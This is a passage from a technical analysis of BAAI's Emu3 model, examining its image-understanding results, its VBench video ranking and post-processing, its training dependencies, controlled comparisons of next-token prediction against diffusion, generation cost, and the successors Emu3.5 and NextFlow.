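EVEv2's contributors had little reason to make Emu3 look bad, since most of the leading ones worked at BAAI and Emu3's project lead, Xinlong Wang, is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. Like Emu3, EVEv2 has no pretrained image encoder, but unlike Emu3, it starts from a strong pretrained language model, Qwen2.5. It also doesn't tokenize images. A small two-layer network converts patches of pixels directly into lists of numbers, without a codebook.

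In a pilot experiment, Diao and colleagues compared three ways of feeding images to the same language model, Vicuna-7B: a pretrained CLIP encoder, a discrete tokenizer of the same family as Emu3's, and a single new transformer layer. They trained each version on up to 49 million captioned images and then on instruction data, and tested it on GQA, SEED-Bench, TextVQA and ScienceQA.

The CLIP version did best at first, which is unsurprising because CLIP had already trained on 400 million image–text pairs. The version with the new layer caught up as the data grew. The tokenizer version stayed behind even with the most data. Diao and colleagues attribute this gap to the detail lost when patches become tokens, and to the tokenizer's training, which teaches it to rebuild pictures and not to connect them with language.

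This is the most direct evidence that Emu3's design hurts image understanding. It suggests that the discrete tokens are the cause, since the other encoder-free version did well. However, the experiment used much less data than a full pretraining run, and it added the tokenizer to an existing language model, whereas Emu3 learned text and image tokens together. Emu3's OCRBench score also shows that a model with a tokenizer can still read text in images well. EVEv2 can't generate images, while discrete tokens allow Emu3 to generate them by next-token prediction.

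Models that do both tasks have also overtaken Emu3. *Show-o2*, from June 2025, compares several on MMMU:

| Model | Size of language model | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| Emu3 | 8B | 31.6 |
| Janus-Pro | 7B | 41.0 |
| Mogao | 7B | 44.2 |
| Show-o2 | 7B | 48.9 |
| BAGEL | 14B | 55.3 |

Janus-Pro, Mogao, BAGEL and Show-o2 all answer questions much better than Emu3 and can still generate images, but none uses Emu3's method for both tasks. Janus-Pro, Mogao and BAGEL have one visual system for understanding images and another for generating them. Show-o2 uses the same visual input for both, but part of the network that processes it started from the weights of SigLIP, a pretrained image encoder. It also started from a pretrained language model, and it generates images with flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion. Its developers note that encoder-free models often perform worse than those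 with visual features already matched to text. Adding pretrained parts back in seems to have helped, though newer data and language models probably account for some of the gain.

More computation also improves encoder-free models, but not equally on all tests. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports scores for four encoder-free training runs, the largest with ten times the computation of the smallest:

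| Test | Smallest run | Largest run | Emu3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 57.1 | 69.8 | 58.5 |
| SEED-Bench | 53.7 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| TextVQA | 35.9 | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| DocVQA | 16.8 | 40.9 | 76.3 |
| ChartQA | 37.9 | 48.1 | 68.6 |
| MMMU | 27.8 | 31.9 | 31.6 |

The Emu3 scores come from its preprint, and the training and test settings differ, so the last column is only roughly comparable. Scores rise by 24 points on DocVQA and almost 18 on TextVQA, but only four on MMMU. Even the largest run scores much lower than Emu3 on charts and documents, but it scores 11 points higher on MMBench and about the same on MMMU.

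## Video generation

In the preprint's video comparison, Emu3 ranks fifth of fourteen models. It beats OpenSora-1.2 but trails the best commercial systems, Gen-3 and Kling. Its rank depends heavily on how much motion its videos contain. The BAAI team ran the videos through two extra networks before scoring them.

### How VBench works

The comparison uses VBench (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023), an automatic benchmark that divides video generation into 16 dimensions and measures each with a separate tool.

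Seven dimensions cover how a video looks, whatever the prompt was:

- Subject consistency and background consistency measure whether a person, object or setting keeps the same appearance from frame to frame.
- Temporal flickering measures unwanted changes in fine detail, and motion smoothness measures jerkiness.
- Dynamic degree measures how often a model's videos contain large movements.
- Aesthetic quality measures beauty, and imaging quality measures faults such as noise and blur.

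The other nine measure how well the video matches the prompt. Six check for a requested object, several objects together, a human action, a color, a spatial arrangement or a scene. Two check the visual style and the style of movement, such as a camera pan. The last measures the overall fit between video and text.

A full run uses 946 prompts, usually with five videos for each. AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the manual for a testing toolkit, explains how the official code combines the results. The software first rescales each dimension between a fixed minimum and maximum. It then averages the first seven into a quality score, with dynamic degree at half weight, and the other nine into a semantic score. Quality counts four times as much as semantics:

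Total = (4 × quality + semantic) / 5

Each full-weight quality dimension makes up 12.3% of the total score, dynamic degree 6.2%, and each semantic dimension 2.2%, so a model can follow prompts poorly and still get a good total.

### The ranking

*Emu3* compares the model with 13 diffusion models and reports the total VBench score and 11 of the benchmark's 16 dimensions. The quality and semantic scores below come from VBench's public leaderboard, except Emu3's, which come from *InfinityStar* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), a ByteDance paper on a later video model.

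| Model | Total | Quality | Semantic | Dynamic degree | Human action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-3 | 82.32 | 84.11 | 75.17 | 60.14 | 96.40 |
| Kling | 81.85 | 83.39 | 75.68 | 46.94 | 93.40 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 81.61 | 82.75 | 77.04 | 70.97 | 99.40 |
| T2V-Turbo | 81.01 | – | – | 49.17 | 95.20 |
| Emu3 | 80.96 | 84.09 | 68.43 | 79.27 | 77.71 |
| Pika | 80.69 | 82.92 | 71.77 | 47.50 | 86.20 |
| Gen-2 | 80.58 | 82.47 | 73.03 | 18.89 | 89.20 |
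| VideoCrafter-2.0 | 80.44 | 82.20 | 73.42 | 42.50 | 95.00 |
| AnimateDiff-V2 | 80.27 | 82.90 | 69.75 | 40.83 | 92.60 |
| OpenSora-1.2 | 79.76 | 81.35 | 73.39 | 42.39 | 91.20 |
| Show-1 | 78.93 | 80.42 | 72.98 | 44.44 | 95.60 |
| OpenSoraPlan-1.1 | 78.00 | 80.91 | 66.38 | 47.72 | 86.80 |
| LaVie | 77.08 | 78.78 | 70.31 | 49.72 | 96.80 |
| ModelScope | 75.75 | 78.05 | 66.54 | 66.39 | 92.40 |

Emu3's total score is 1.36 points below that of the leader, Gen-3. That gap is smaller than the 1.74 points between Gen-3 and Runway's previous model, Gen-2, so it is fair to call Emu3's and Gen-3's totals "comparable".

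The BAAI team calls the 13 rivals the best-performing models, but the list is incomplete. It omits two versions of Vchitect-2.0, an open model, that are on VBench's leaderboard with dates one to two weeks before the preprint and scores of 82.24 and 81.57. Adding them would put Emu3 seventh. The team may have finished its table before these versions appeared. CogVideoX-2B, from August 2024, scored 80.91, almost the same as Emu3, with about a quarter as many parameters.

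Emu3 did far better than earlier models that also predict video tokens with a transformer. One of them, CogVideo (2022), has a total score of 67.01 on the same leaderboard.

### Quality and semantic scores

Among the 13 models in the table with both quality and semantic scores, Emu3 ranks second in quality, 0.02 points behind Gen-3, but eleventh in semantics. If the two scores counted equally toward the total, Emu3 would fall to tenth, below OpenSora-1.2.

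Emu3 doesn't seem to have a serious weakness in the five dimensions that the preprint omits. The two missing quality dimensions, worked out from the quality score, average about 79 after rescaling, compared with 77 to 83 for the rival models. The three missing semantic dimensions, worked out from the semantic score, average about 73, slightly below the rivals' range of 74 to 80.

Within the semantic part, Emu3's worst results are for human action and scene. Only OpenSoraPlan-1.1 scores lower than Emu3's 37.11 on scene. On spatial relationships, however, Emu3's 68.73 is the second highest score of the fourteen models, behind Kling's 73.03. This is another surprise after its poor position score on GenEval.

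### Movement and human actions

VBench measures dynamic degree by estimating how far each part of the picture moves between frames and counting the videos with large movements. Huang and colleagues included this measure because a nearly frozen video can get excellent scores for consistency and smoothness. Gen-2, for example, has the highest smoothness in the table (99.58) and by far the lowest dynamic degree (18.89).

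The prompts for dynamic degree describe moving subjects, such as animals and vehicles, so a still video would fail, but more movement isn't necessarily better. The score doesn't reflect whether the right thing moves or whether it moves believably. HiGen, an open diffusion model on VBench's leaderboard, has a dynamic degree of 99.17 but a total of 77.34, because its videos are inconsistent and often don't match the prompt.

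Emu3 partly avoids the trade-off between motion and consistency. Its dynamic degree of 79.27 is the highest in the preprint's table, yet it ranks third for background consistency and fifth for smoothness, though only eleventh for subject consistency. The BAAI team removed clips with almost no motion from the video training data, which may explain some of the movement.

Without this movement, Emu3's rank would be much lower. The rivals' median dynamic degree is 47.50. If Emu3 had that score and nothing else changed, its total would drop by

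(79.27 − 47.50) × 0.0615 ≈ 1.96

to 79.00, which is tenth place and below OpenSora-1.2. This is somewhat too harsh, since calmer videos would probably gain a little in consistency.

Two leaderboard entries for Open-Sora-2.0, a successor to OpenSora-1.2, illustrate how dynamic degree affects the total score. Both entries, from March 2025, have almost the same semantic score, but their dynamic degrees are 20.74 and 71.39. The entry with the higher dynamic degree has a total of 84.34, compared with 81.71 for the other. This moves the model from just below Kling to just above OpenAI's Sora, even though its smoothness and subject consistency are slightly lower.

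Human action is a better test of whether the movement makes sense. Each of its 100 prompts names an action, and a recognition model checks whether a person in the video performs it. Emu3 scores 77.71, while every rival scores above 86. Although Emu3's videos move the most, the people in them are the least likely to perform the requested action. This has little effect on the total score, because raising Emu3's human action score to the rivals' median of 93.40 would add only 0.35 points.

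Short prompts may be partly to blame, as they were on GenEval. VBench's team tested Wan2.2, a newer diffusion model, with and without a prompt rewriter:

| Wan2.2 | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Human action | 83.40 | 96.40 |
| Scene | 34.38 | 56.80 |
| Semantic score | 72.92 | 79.50 |
| Total | 82.61 | 84.23 |

With the original prompts, Wan2.2 is weak in the same areas as Emu3. The BAAI team doesn't mention rewriting the video prompts, and Liu and colleagues, who mark the models that used a rewriter, leave Emu3 unmarked. CogVideoX-5B used a rewriter, according to the leaderboard. A gain from rewriting as large as Wan2.2's would lift Emu3 above Gen-3, but other models gain much less. The entries for CogVideoX1.5-5B with and without rewriting differ by 0.16 points.

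### Who generated and scored the videos

The VBench team generated and scored the videos for 12 of the 13 competing models, all except T2V-Turbo. Emu3 isn't on the leaderboard's list of models the team scored, and the preprint presents the evaluation as BAAI's own work.

Who generates the videos can change the score by more than the gaps between many of these models. The small version of Wan2.1, an earlier model in the Wan series, scored 84.26 in total when its developers generated the videos and 83.31 when VBench's team did. Nearly all of the difference comes from the semantic score, which fell from 80.09 to 75.65. Dynamic degree also fell, from 85.56 to 65.19, but gains in the other quality dimensions almost made up for it. Developers may know the best settings for their model, so their higher score isn't necessarily unfair, but Emu3 had this advantage and most of its rivals didn't.

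The BAAI team may also have used a different number of videos. With the standard five videos for each of the 100 human-action prompts, a score can only be a multiple of 0.2. All 13 rivals' scores are multiples of 0.2, but Emu3's 77.71 is not. A smaller sample would be understandable, because at about 123,000 tokens a clip, a full run of VBench would require Emu3 to generate more than half a billion tokens.

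### Stabilization and super-resolution

Before the BAAI team scored the videos from Emu3 and its tokenizer, two more networks processed them to improve visual quality and consistency over time, according to an appendix to the preprint.

The first is a stabilization network, which the team built from the temporal VAE of Stable Video Diffusion, an open diffusion model. The VAE compresses and rebuilds video, while a separate part of the model removes noise step by step. To teach the network to repair the kinds of errors Emu3's tokenizer makes, the team passed real clips through the tokenizer and back, then trained the network to turn the damaged copies into the originals.

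The second network does super-resolution, enlarging a picture or video fourfold by adding pixels and plausible detail. The team trained it on small crops from videos larger than 1024×1024 pixels.

The stabilization network should reduce flicker and jerkiness, and the super-resolution network should reduce blur. VBench measures all three as part of its quality score, where each has a large weight. Rescaling further increases the effect of smoothness and flicker. VBench treats 70.60 as the lowest possible smoothness score and 99.75 as the highest, so a one-point gain in raw smoothness adds about 0.42 points to the total. A one-point gain in the raw flicker score adds about 0.33. If the stabilizer improved both scores by one point, it would account for more than half of Emu3's 1.20-point lead over OpenSora-1.2.

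The BAAI team gives no scores for the unprocessed videos, so the real effect is unknown. Two comparisons on the leaderboard give a rough idea:

- Vchitect-2.0 scores 82.24 with VEnhancer, a separate enhancement model, and its 2-billion-parameter version scores 81.57 without it. The underlying models may differ too, so VEnhancer may not explain all of the 0.67 points.
- LaVie scores 77.11 with extra frames inserted between the originals and 77.08 without them.

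If processing had added 0.67 points to Emu3's total, the unprocessed videos would come eighth instead of fifth and would still beat OpenSora-1.2.

It's less clear whether the rivals' videos had similar treatment. VBench's team labels the Vchitect-2.0 entry that used VEnhancer, and none of the 12 rivals it tested has such a label. But Gen-3, Kling, Gen-2 and Pika are commercial services, and their developers may well clean up videos before users see them. VBench's team also ran Kling in its "high-performance mode". The open models are a safer comparison because most of their scores probably reflect what the released software produces.

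Emu3's video score reflects the combined work of Emu3 and two extra networks that stabilize and enlarge its output, so its lead over OpenSora-1.2 can't show that next-token prediction alone makes better video than diffusion. OpenSora-1.2 is also much smaller than Emu3, so the comparison would be imprecise even without the extra processing. For someone who only wants a video, the extra networks don't matter as long as they come with the model.

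### The conflict over Kling and Gen-3

Zhidx reported that Emu3 surpassed Kling and Gen-3. In the preprint, the BAAI team concedes that it trails both, and the totals agree.

The Nature version may contain a new evaluation, perhaps with a rewriter, a better-trained model or different versions of Kling and Gen-3. Zhidx may also have misread a narrower claim. Emu3 does beat both models on dynamic degree and background consistency, and its quality score is higher than Kling's but not Gen-3's.

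Later research doesn't show a higher score for Emu3. In November 2025, Liu and colleagues still listed it at 80.96 and Gen-3 at 82.32. But they may have copied the preprint's figure, and their paper came out before the Nature article, so the conflict remains unresolved.

### Weaknesses and successors of VBench

Huang and colleagues warned against reducing video quality to a single number, because it hides a model's strengths and weaknesses and because users want different things. VBench's total score is such a number, and Emu3 is a good example of the problem.

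The evidence that VBench matches human judgment is also limited. People compared pairs of videos on one dimension at a time, and Huang and colleagues report that the results correlated closely with the automatic scores. But the study covered only four models, all from 2023 or earlier, whose clips were typically about two seconds long. Agreement on individual dimensions also doesn't show that quality should count four times as much as semantics, or that people would prefer the model with the higher total.

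Some newer results look odd. The smallest Wan2.1 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, scores 84.26 in its developers' entry, almost the same as Sora's 84.28. Google's Veo 3 scores 85.06, more than three points below IPOW, an open model that leads the list with 88.26. IPOW's dynamic degree is 95.56 and Veo 3's is 72.43, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the gap. The ranking alone is weak evidence that people would prefer IPOW, though they might.

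VBench++ (2024) keeps VBench's 16 dimensions and adds images for testing models that animate a picture. VBench-2.0 (2025) replaces those dimensions with 18 new ones, grouped under human fidelity, controllability, creativity, physics and common sense. They include human anatomy, whether a person keeps the same identity, and whether events happen in the requested order. VBench-2.0 would be a more useful test of Emu3's movement, since the original benchmark can rate a video as highly dynamic even if a body in it is distorted.

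### Autoregressive and diffusion video since Emu3

Emu3 is autoregressive, meaning that it generates video in sequence. Most diffusion models instead generate all the frames at once, so early frames can adjust to later ones. According to *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025), this makes a clip very consistent over time but rules out interactive generation. An autoregressive model can show the first frames while still generating later ones, and a user can change the instructions partway through.

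*Evolution of Video Generative Foundations*, a 2026 survey, points to another theoretical advantage: autoregressive training directly maximizes the exact probability of the training videos, while diffusion training uses an approximation. So far this hasn't given autoregressive models a lead in quality. *BAgger* (2025) credits large diffusion models with most of the best results, and *Accelerating Video Inverse Problem Solvers with Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (2026) describes them as dominant among open models. More than 40 entries on VBench's leaderboard now have a higher total score than Emu3.

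The strongest evidence for Emu3's general approach comes from InfinityStar, a model Liu and colleagues built at ByteDance. Like Emu3, it has 8 billion parameters and predicts discrete tokens.

| Model | Method | Parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goku | Diffusion | 2B | 84.85 |
| Wan 2.1 | Diffusion | 14B | 84.70 |
| InfinityStar, rewritten prompts | Discrete tokens | 8B | 83.74 |
| HunyuanVideo | Diffusion | 13B | 83.24 |
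| Emu3 | Discrete tokens | 8B | 80.96 |

In a study by InfinityStar's developers, people who compared videos side by side also preferred InfinityStar to HunyuanVideo on every measure. So by late 2025, a model built on discrete tokens could match a leading open diffusion model, though not beat the best ones.

InfinityStar leads Emu3 mostly because it follows prompts better. Its semantic score is 79.78, compared with Emu3's 68.43, while its quality score is only 0.64 points higher. Part of the semantic lead could come from the rewriter.

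For each section of video, InfinityStar first predicts a very coarse grid of tokens, then a series of finer grids that add detail. It produces all the tokens in a grid at once, so it takes far fewer steps than Emu3, which predicts one patch after another. Liu and colleagues criticize Emu3's method as extremely slow. On a single GPU, InfinityStar made a five-second 720p video in 58 seconds, while Wan 2.1 took 1,864 seconds. InfinityStar's tokenizer started from Wan 2.1's compression network, so InfinityStar too benefited from a part made for a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that InfinityStar can lose fine detail when there is a lot of movement.

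Other researchers have combined the two methods. *Q-ARVD* (2026) describes a shift toward models that generate frames or short chunks in order but use diffusion to make each one. Like Emu3, these hybrids predict each part of a video from the parts before it, but the parts are whole frames or chunks instead of tokens. CausVid is a hybrid trained to imitate an ordinary diffusion model but generate video faster. In January 2025 it scored 84.27, level with Sora, on videos that its developers generated.

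NOVA, a hybrid with only 0.6 billion parameters, has a total of 80.12 in the table that Liu and colleagues compiled, below Emu3 and most of the diffusion models. The claim in *SAGA* (2026) that NOVA has better quality than pure diffusion models therefore needs checking.

Errors can accumulate in both hybrid and purely autoregressive models. During training, a model usually continues from real frames, but in use it has to continue from its own imperfect ones, so small mistakes can grow. *STARFlow-V* (2025) reports that videos from a fully autoregressive version of NOVA grew blurrier until the content collapsed. Self Forcing, a training method for hybrids, reduces the problem by having the model continue from its own output during training.

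Emu3 could face the same difficulty in longer videos. The BAAI team reports that the model can extend a two-second clip by eight seconds and gives examples, but no scores. Emu3's total VBench score is therefore little evidence of how well it generates long videos, which are supposed to be a strength of the autoregressive approach.

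## Whether one model replaced the specialized parts

Emu3's results are good evidence that one architecture can handle image, video and vision-language tasks. But the scores came from different trained versions of Emu3, so they don't show that a single trained network can do all of these tasks. Emu3 also depended on specialized models for much of its training data.

### One architecture

Emu3 needs only its transformer and its vision tokenizer to generate an image or answer a question about one. In *Emu3*, the BAAI team describes this as "dispensing with diffusion and CLIP entirely". That is accurate for images, at least for the networks used at inference, but less accurate for video, because the clips used in the evaluation also went through a super-resolution network and a stabilization network built from part of a diffusion model.

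Emu3's tokenizer is itself a specialized part, since the team trained it separately to do one job. Emu3 hasn't removed this component, but SDXL also has a network that compresses and rebuilds images, so Emu3 needs nothing extra here.

### Separate versions for generation and understanding

After pretraining, the BAAI team adapted the model in two directions. For generation, it continued training on high-quality pictures and videos, a step it calls quality fine-tuning. The model still learned to predict the next token, but only vision tokens counted toward the loss. The team also increased the training images from 512 to 720 pixels. It then used preference training (DPO) on this version to produce Emu3-DPO.

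For vision-language understanding, the team trained a separate copy of the pretrained model on images with text and on plain text, this time giving vision tokens a loss weight of 0. It then instruction-tuned this copy on questions and answers.

Emu3's image-generation and question-answering scores come from different networks, both post-trained from the same pretrained model. Neither round of post-training covered the other skill, and the preprint doesn't report how well the generation version answers questions or the understanding version generates images. *Multimodal Flow* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the generation version separately as Emu3-Gen.

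A user who wants Emu3 both to generate images and video and to answer questions about images has to store two networks with 8 billion parameters each. The main networks of SDXL (2.6 billion), LLaVA-1.6 (7 billion) and OpenSora-1.2 (1.1 billion) total 10.7 billion parameters, plus the encoders they need. Replacing these three models with the tested versions of Emu3 would therefore save little memory, if any. The saving is in pretraining, usually the most expensive stage, which the BAAI team had to do only once.

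Later work suggests that one network can both understand and generate images. Tao and colleagues report their main results from a single version of their model, MF-1, tuned on both tasks together. Its main network has 1.6 billion parameters. MF-1 averages 75.3 on VQAv2, MMBench and POPE, compared with 72.9 for Emu3's understanding version, and scores 83.44 on DPG-Bench, compared with 80.60 for Emu3's generation version. However, MF-1 uses pretrained image and text encoders, and it generates both text and images with flow matching instead of next-token prediction.

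BAAI also switched to joint post-training for Emu3.5. Cui and colleagues tuned one model on about 150 billion tokens covering text, questions about images, image generation, image editing and several tasks that mix text and images. Their experiments include no standard tests of image understanding, so it's unclear whether the joint model answers questions about images as well as it generates them.

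### Outside help in training

Emu3 learned to connect prompts with images and video largely from captions that other models wrote. The BAAI team had GPT-4V describe about a million images and used those descriptions to fine-tune Emu2-17B, an earlier BAAI model, which then captioned the rest of the images. For video, GPT-4V described clips from eight sampled frames, and people corrected some of the descriptions. The team then fine-tuned its image captioner on these descriptions to make a video captioner.

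*Generative Multimodal Models are In-Context Learners* (2023), which introduced Emu2, describes a model built from a pretrained CLIP image encoder (EVA-02-CLIP), the language model LLaMA-33B, and the image generator SDXL. The 17-billion-parameter version is too small to contain LLaMA-33B, so some of its parts must be different, but its image encoder is probably similar. Emu3 is supposed to surpass SDXL, which Emu2 uses to generate images but doesn't need for writing captions.

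Specialized models helped choose Emu3's training images: an aesthetic predictor filtered the pretraining data, and the team used preference scores to select images before DPO. The preprint doesn't name the systems that made the AI-generated training images, but many were probably diffusion models, which dominated the field at the time.

None of these models runs when someone uses Emu3, which matters to anyone who has to install and maintain the system. In principle, people could have written the captions and chosen the pictures instead.

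The reply is weaker if the question is whether the field still needs specialized models. Emu3 shows that next-token prediction can reach these scores when other models prepare the data, but not that it could do so without them. The preprint doesn't include a training run with only human-written captions, so it's unclear how much the model-written captions contributed.

For Emu3.5, Cui and colleagues at BAAI rewrote the captions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with its own image encoder. A model like Emu3 could perhaps caption its successor's data instead, which would end the dependence on a separate captioning model. They also started from Qwen3, a pretrained language model, and trained the tokenizer partly to match the features of SigLIP, another image encoder. In reinforcement learning, they used CLIP to estimate how well pictures fit the prompt and based the reward partly on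 that estimate. The original Emu3 is a purer test of whether one model can replace the specialized parts, because its main network started from scratch.

### Comparing methods instead of products

The comparison between Emu3 and SDXL is between two finished systems. Emu3 has about three times as many parameters, newer training data and more detailed captions, while SDXL has a pretrained text encoder. The comparisons with LLaVA-1.6 and OpenSora-1.2 are similarly uneven. The preprint's description of training doesn't give total compute, so readers can't adjust for that either. Any of these differences could explain why Emu3 scores higher or lower than another model.

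In *Computational Tradeoffs in Image Synthesis*, Kilian, Jampani and Zettlemoyer (2024) isolated the effect of the method by training diffusion and next-token models of four sizes, up to about 3 billion parameters, on the same web images. They used compression networks of similar quality and compared results at equal amounts of computation.

The next-token models followed prompts clearly better, as measured by CLIP. They also produced better images when trained with little compute, but the trends suggested that diffusion would eventually catch up. Two of the three researchers worked at Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, so they had no obvious reason to favor next-token prediction. However, the images were only 256×256. Both kinds of model also received the prompt through a CLIP text encoder, so the study doesn't test Emu3's way of processing prompts, in which the same network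 handles text and images.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *iFSQ*, went further and gave both methods the same tokenizer. It describes each patch with d numbers and rounds each number to one of L levels. A diffusion model can use the rounded numbers directly. A next-token model needs a single token, so the software treats the levels q₁ to q_d as digits in base L:

token = q₁ × L^(d−1) + q₂ × L^(d−2) + … + q_d

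If each patch has four numbers, each with a level of 0, 1 or 2, then the levels 2, 2, 1 and 0 give 2 × 27 + 2 × 9 + 1 × 3 + 0 = 75.

The next-token models improved faster early in training, but the diffusion models produced better images in the end. Lin and colleagues suspect that generating patches in a strict order limits quality. Their result fits the trend that Kilian and colleagues saw, but it covers only image quality on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs. It does not cover prompt following.

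*iFSQ* used LlamaGen as its next-token model. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), which introduced LlamaGen, reports that it beat popular diffusion models at generating images of a named category of object. The *iFSQ* finding suggests that such an advantage may not hold once both methods share a tokenizer and train for long enough.

*Transfusion* (2024) reports the experiment closest to Emu3's design. It compares two kinds of model that handle text and images in one transformer. One follows Chameleon's recipe and predicts image tokens, as Emu3 does, while the other uses diffusion for images. The largest model of each kind had 7 billion parameters, and both trained on the same half trillion tokens and patches.

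| Test | Image tokens | Diffusion for images |
|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 29.6 | 16.8 |
| Image captioning (CIDEr) | 18.0 | 27.2 |
| Text questions, % correct | 59.1 | 61.5 |

The diffusion version needed about 1/34 of the computation to match the other version's FID. It was also better at text, although both versions learned text by next-token prediction. In smaller models, adding image tokens to training lowered accuracy on text questions from 51.9% to 48.9%. One explanation is that text and image tokens compete for probability in the model's output. The same competition could partly explain Emu3's weak scores on expert questions, but the preprint has no experiment on this.

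The 34-fold gap probably overstates the disadvantage of Emu3's method. Changes that kept Chameleon's training stable also made it less efficient, and Emu3 later got much better image scores with the same basic approach. But *Transfusion* also supports the suspicion that processing patches in a strict order makes images worse. When a small version of the diffusion model could use only earlier patches, its FID worsened from 20.3 to 61.3.

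### Combining the two methods

The most recent controlled study suggests that the methods work better together. Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Know, then Draw*, trained small models on equal numbers of images. The first four in this table have about 400 million parameters:

| Training method | GenEval | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion on pixels | 61.2 | 62.6 |
| Diffusion on compressed images | 57.3 | 64.3 |
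| Diffusion on compressed images, then pixels | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Token prediction, then diffusion on pixels | 65.5 | 71.1 |
| Token prediction only, Emu3.5's tokenizer | 57.5 | 65.9 |

The last model has no diffusion stage, so it is smaller, at about 250 million parameters, but it roughly matches ordinary diffusion on compressed images. This is encouraging for Emu3's approach, although this smaller model predicted its tokens in random order instead of row by row and used a separate text encoder.

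Adding diffusion to that model made it slightly worse, at 54.7 and 63.0. The combination worked well only with a different tokenizer, based on the image encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, which reconstructs images poorly but captures their content better. The best recipe in the study therefore uses a pretrained image encoder and diffusion, the two parts Emu3 was meant to eliminate.

Tao and colleagues report that their flow-matching approach beat both a fully token-based model and a hybrid in a matched comparison. *AR-Omni* (2026), which presents another model without diffusion, acknowledges that diffusion-based systems score higher on images and describes the choice as a trade-off between quality and simplicity.

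These studies suggest that next-token prediction follows prompts better and learns faster, but they show no lasting advantage in image quality. Emu3's results are consistent with that, since it matched SDXL on GenEval's original prompts and beat it on DPG-Bench's long ones.

### What it costs to make a picture

Emu3 generates a 512×512 image by making 4,096 predictions one after another. Diffusion models need far fewer steps. Kilian and colleagues used 50, and *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), which studies models that combine next-token prediction for text with flow matching for images, used 25.

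This doesn't mean that Emu3's method takes more computation. Each diffusion step processes the whole picture, while each prediction in Emu3 processes one new token and reuses stored results for the earlier ones. Generating all 4,096 tokens therefore takes about as much arithmetic as processing the finished picture once. For the largest models that Kilian and colleagues trained, one pass took 3.7 trillion operations with next-token prediction and 4.5 trillion with diffusion. With 50 diffusion steps, the totals are

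- next-token prediction: 3.7 trillion operations
- diffusion: 50 × 4.5 = 225 trillion operations

or about 60 times as many for diffusion. Classifier-free guidance roughly doubles both figures.

The delay comes mostly from moving data. At 2 bytes per parameter, Emu3's weights take up 16 gigabytes, and the chip has to read them again for every token, or about 65 terabytes for one picture. A diffusion model of the same size with 50 steps would read 0.8 terabytes. A company that generates many pictures at once can share each reading of the weights among them, so next-token prediction may be cheap for a busy online service, but this doesn't help a person waiting for one picture.

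Cui and colleagues timed both generations of Emu with ordinary software and with FlagScale, a faster system:

| Model and method | Picture size | Tokens | Ordinary software | FlagScale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emu3, one token at a time | 720×720 | 8,100 | 260 s | 68 s |
| Emu3.5, one token at a time | 1024×1024 | 4,096 | 512 s | 120 s |
| Emu3.5, parallel | 1024×1024 | 4,096 | 22 s | 10 s |

At the same speed per token, Emu3 would need about 34 seconds to generate a 512×512 picture on FlagScale, or a little over two minutes on ordinary software. A five-second video, with 122,880 tokens, would take at least 17 minutes on FlagScale and more than an hour without it. The real video times would be longer because each new token depends on a longer sequence. Diffusion models can also be slow to generate video, and Wan 2.1 needed half an hour for a 720p clip.

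### Emu3.5 and parallel decoding

Emu3.5 is about four times the size of Emu3 and was trained on roughly 13 trillion tokens. Each image token covers a 16×16 block of pixels instead of 8×8, so an image of a given size needs a quarter as many tokens. But each prediction takes longer because the network is larger.

Cui and colleagues added a step called Discrete Diffusion Adaptation to speed up image generation. The adapted model starts with random tokens for the whole picture, then revises them all together over several rounds. Each image token can use information from every other token in the picture, including later ones. The model still generates text one token at a time. Image generation became about 23 times faster on ordinary software and 12 times faster on FlagScale. Quality barely changed, as the GenEval score stayed the same and the DPG-Bench score fell by 0.8 points.

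The fast version of Emu3.5 generates images with a form of diffusion, applied to tokens instead of continuous values, rather than with plain next-token prediction. But nearly all of its training used next-token prediction, and the conversion needed only a few billion tokens. Emu3.5 is therefore good evidence that models can learn well through next-token prediction, but weaker evidence that they should generate images that way.

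The scores that Cui and colleagues report support their claim that Emu3.5 is comparable to Nano Banana, officially Gemini 2.5 Flash Image:

| Test | Emu3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| ImgEdit, editing (out of 5) | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| GEdit-Bench, editing (out of 10) | 7.59 | 7.10 |
| OmniContext, reusing people and objects (out of 10) | 8.82 | 7.84 |
| ICE-Bench, 31 generation and editing tasks | 0.637 | 0.631 |
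| OneIG, English prompts | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| LongText-Bench, writing in pictures | 0.952 | 0.598 |

Emu3.5's largest lead over Gemini, on LongText-Bench, comes mostly from Chinese text, where Gemini scores only 0.326. The two models roughly tie on ICE-Bench, where Gemini does better at generating from a prompt alone, copying a style and preserving faces. ChatGPT rated Emu3.5's illustrated stories better in 49% of comparisons and Gemini's in 41%. For step-by-step robot plans, the figures were 67% and 31%.

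BAAI ran these comparisons itself, with OpenAI models doing much of the judging. The results are still good evidence that predicting tokens can produce pictures at the level of leading commercial systems in 2025. They don't show that next-token prediction achieved this alone, because Emu3.5 also relied on a pretrained language model, SigLIP features and reinforcement learning. For extra detail, users can also replace the normal image decoder with a diffusion model based on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Emu3.5's video decoder is also a diffusion model, based on Wan2.2, so for video BAAI has returned to diffusion, the method Emu3 was meant to replace.

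### NextFlow and prediction by scale

NextFlow, from ByteDance, still predicts tokens in sequence, but it predicts one token at a time only for text. It predicts a picture as a series of finer and finer grids, as InfinityStar does for video.

*VAR RL Done Right* (2026), a paper on training such models, lists 18 grids for a 1024×1024 picture, growing from 1×1 to 64×64 and totaling 10,084 tokens. That is about two and a half times as many as Emu3.5 uses, but NextFlow produces them in 18 steps instead of Emu3.5's 4,096.

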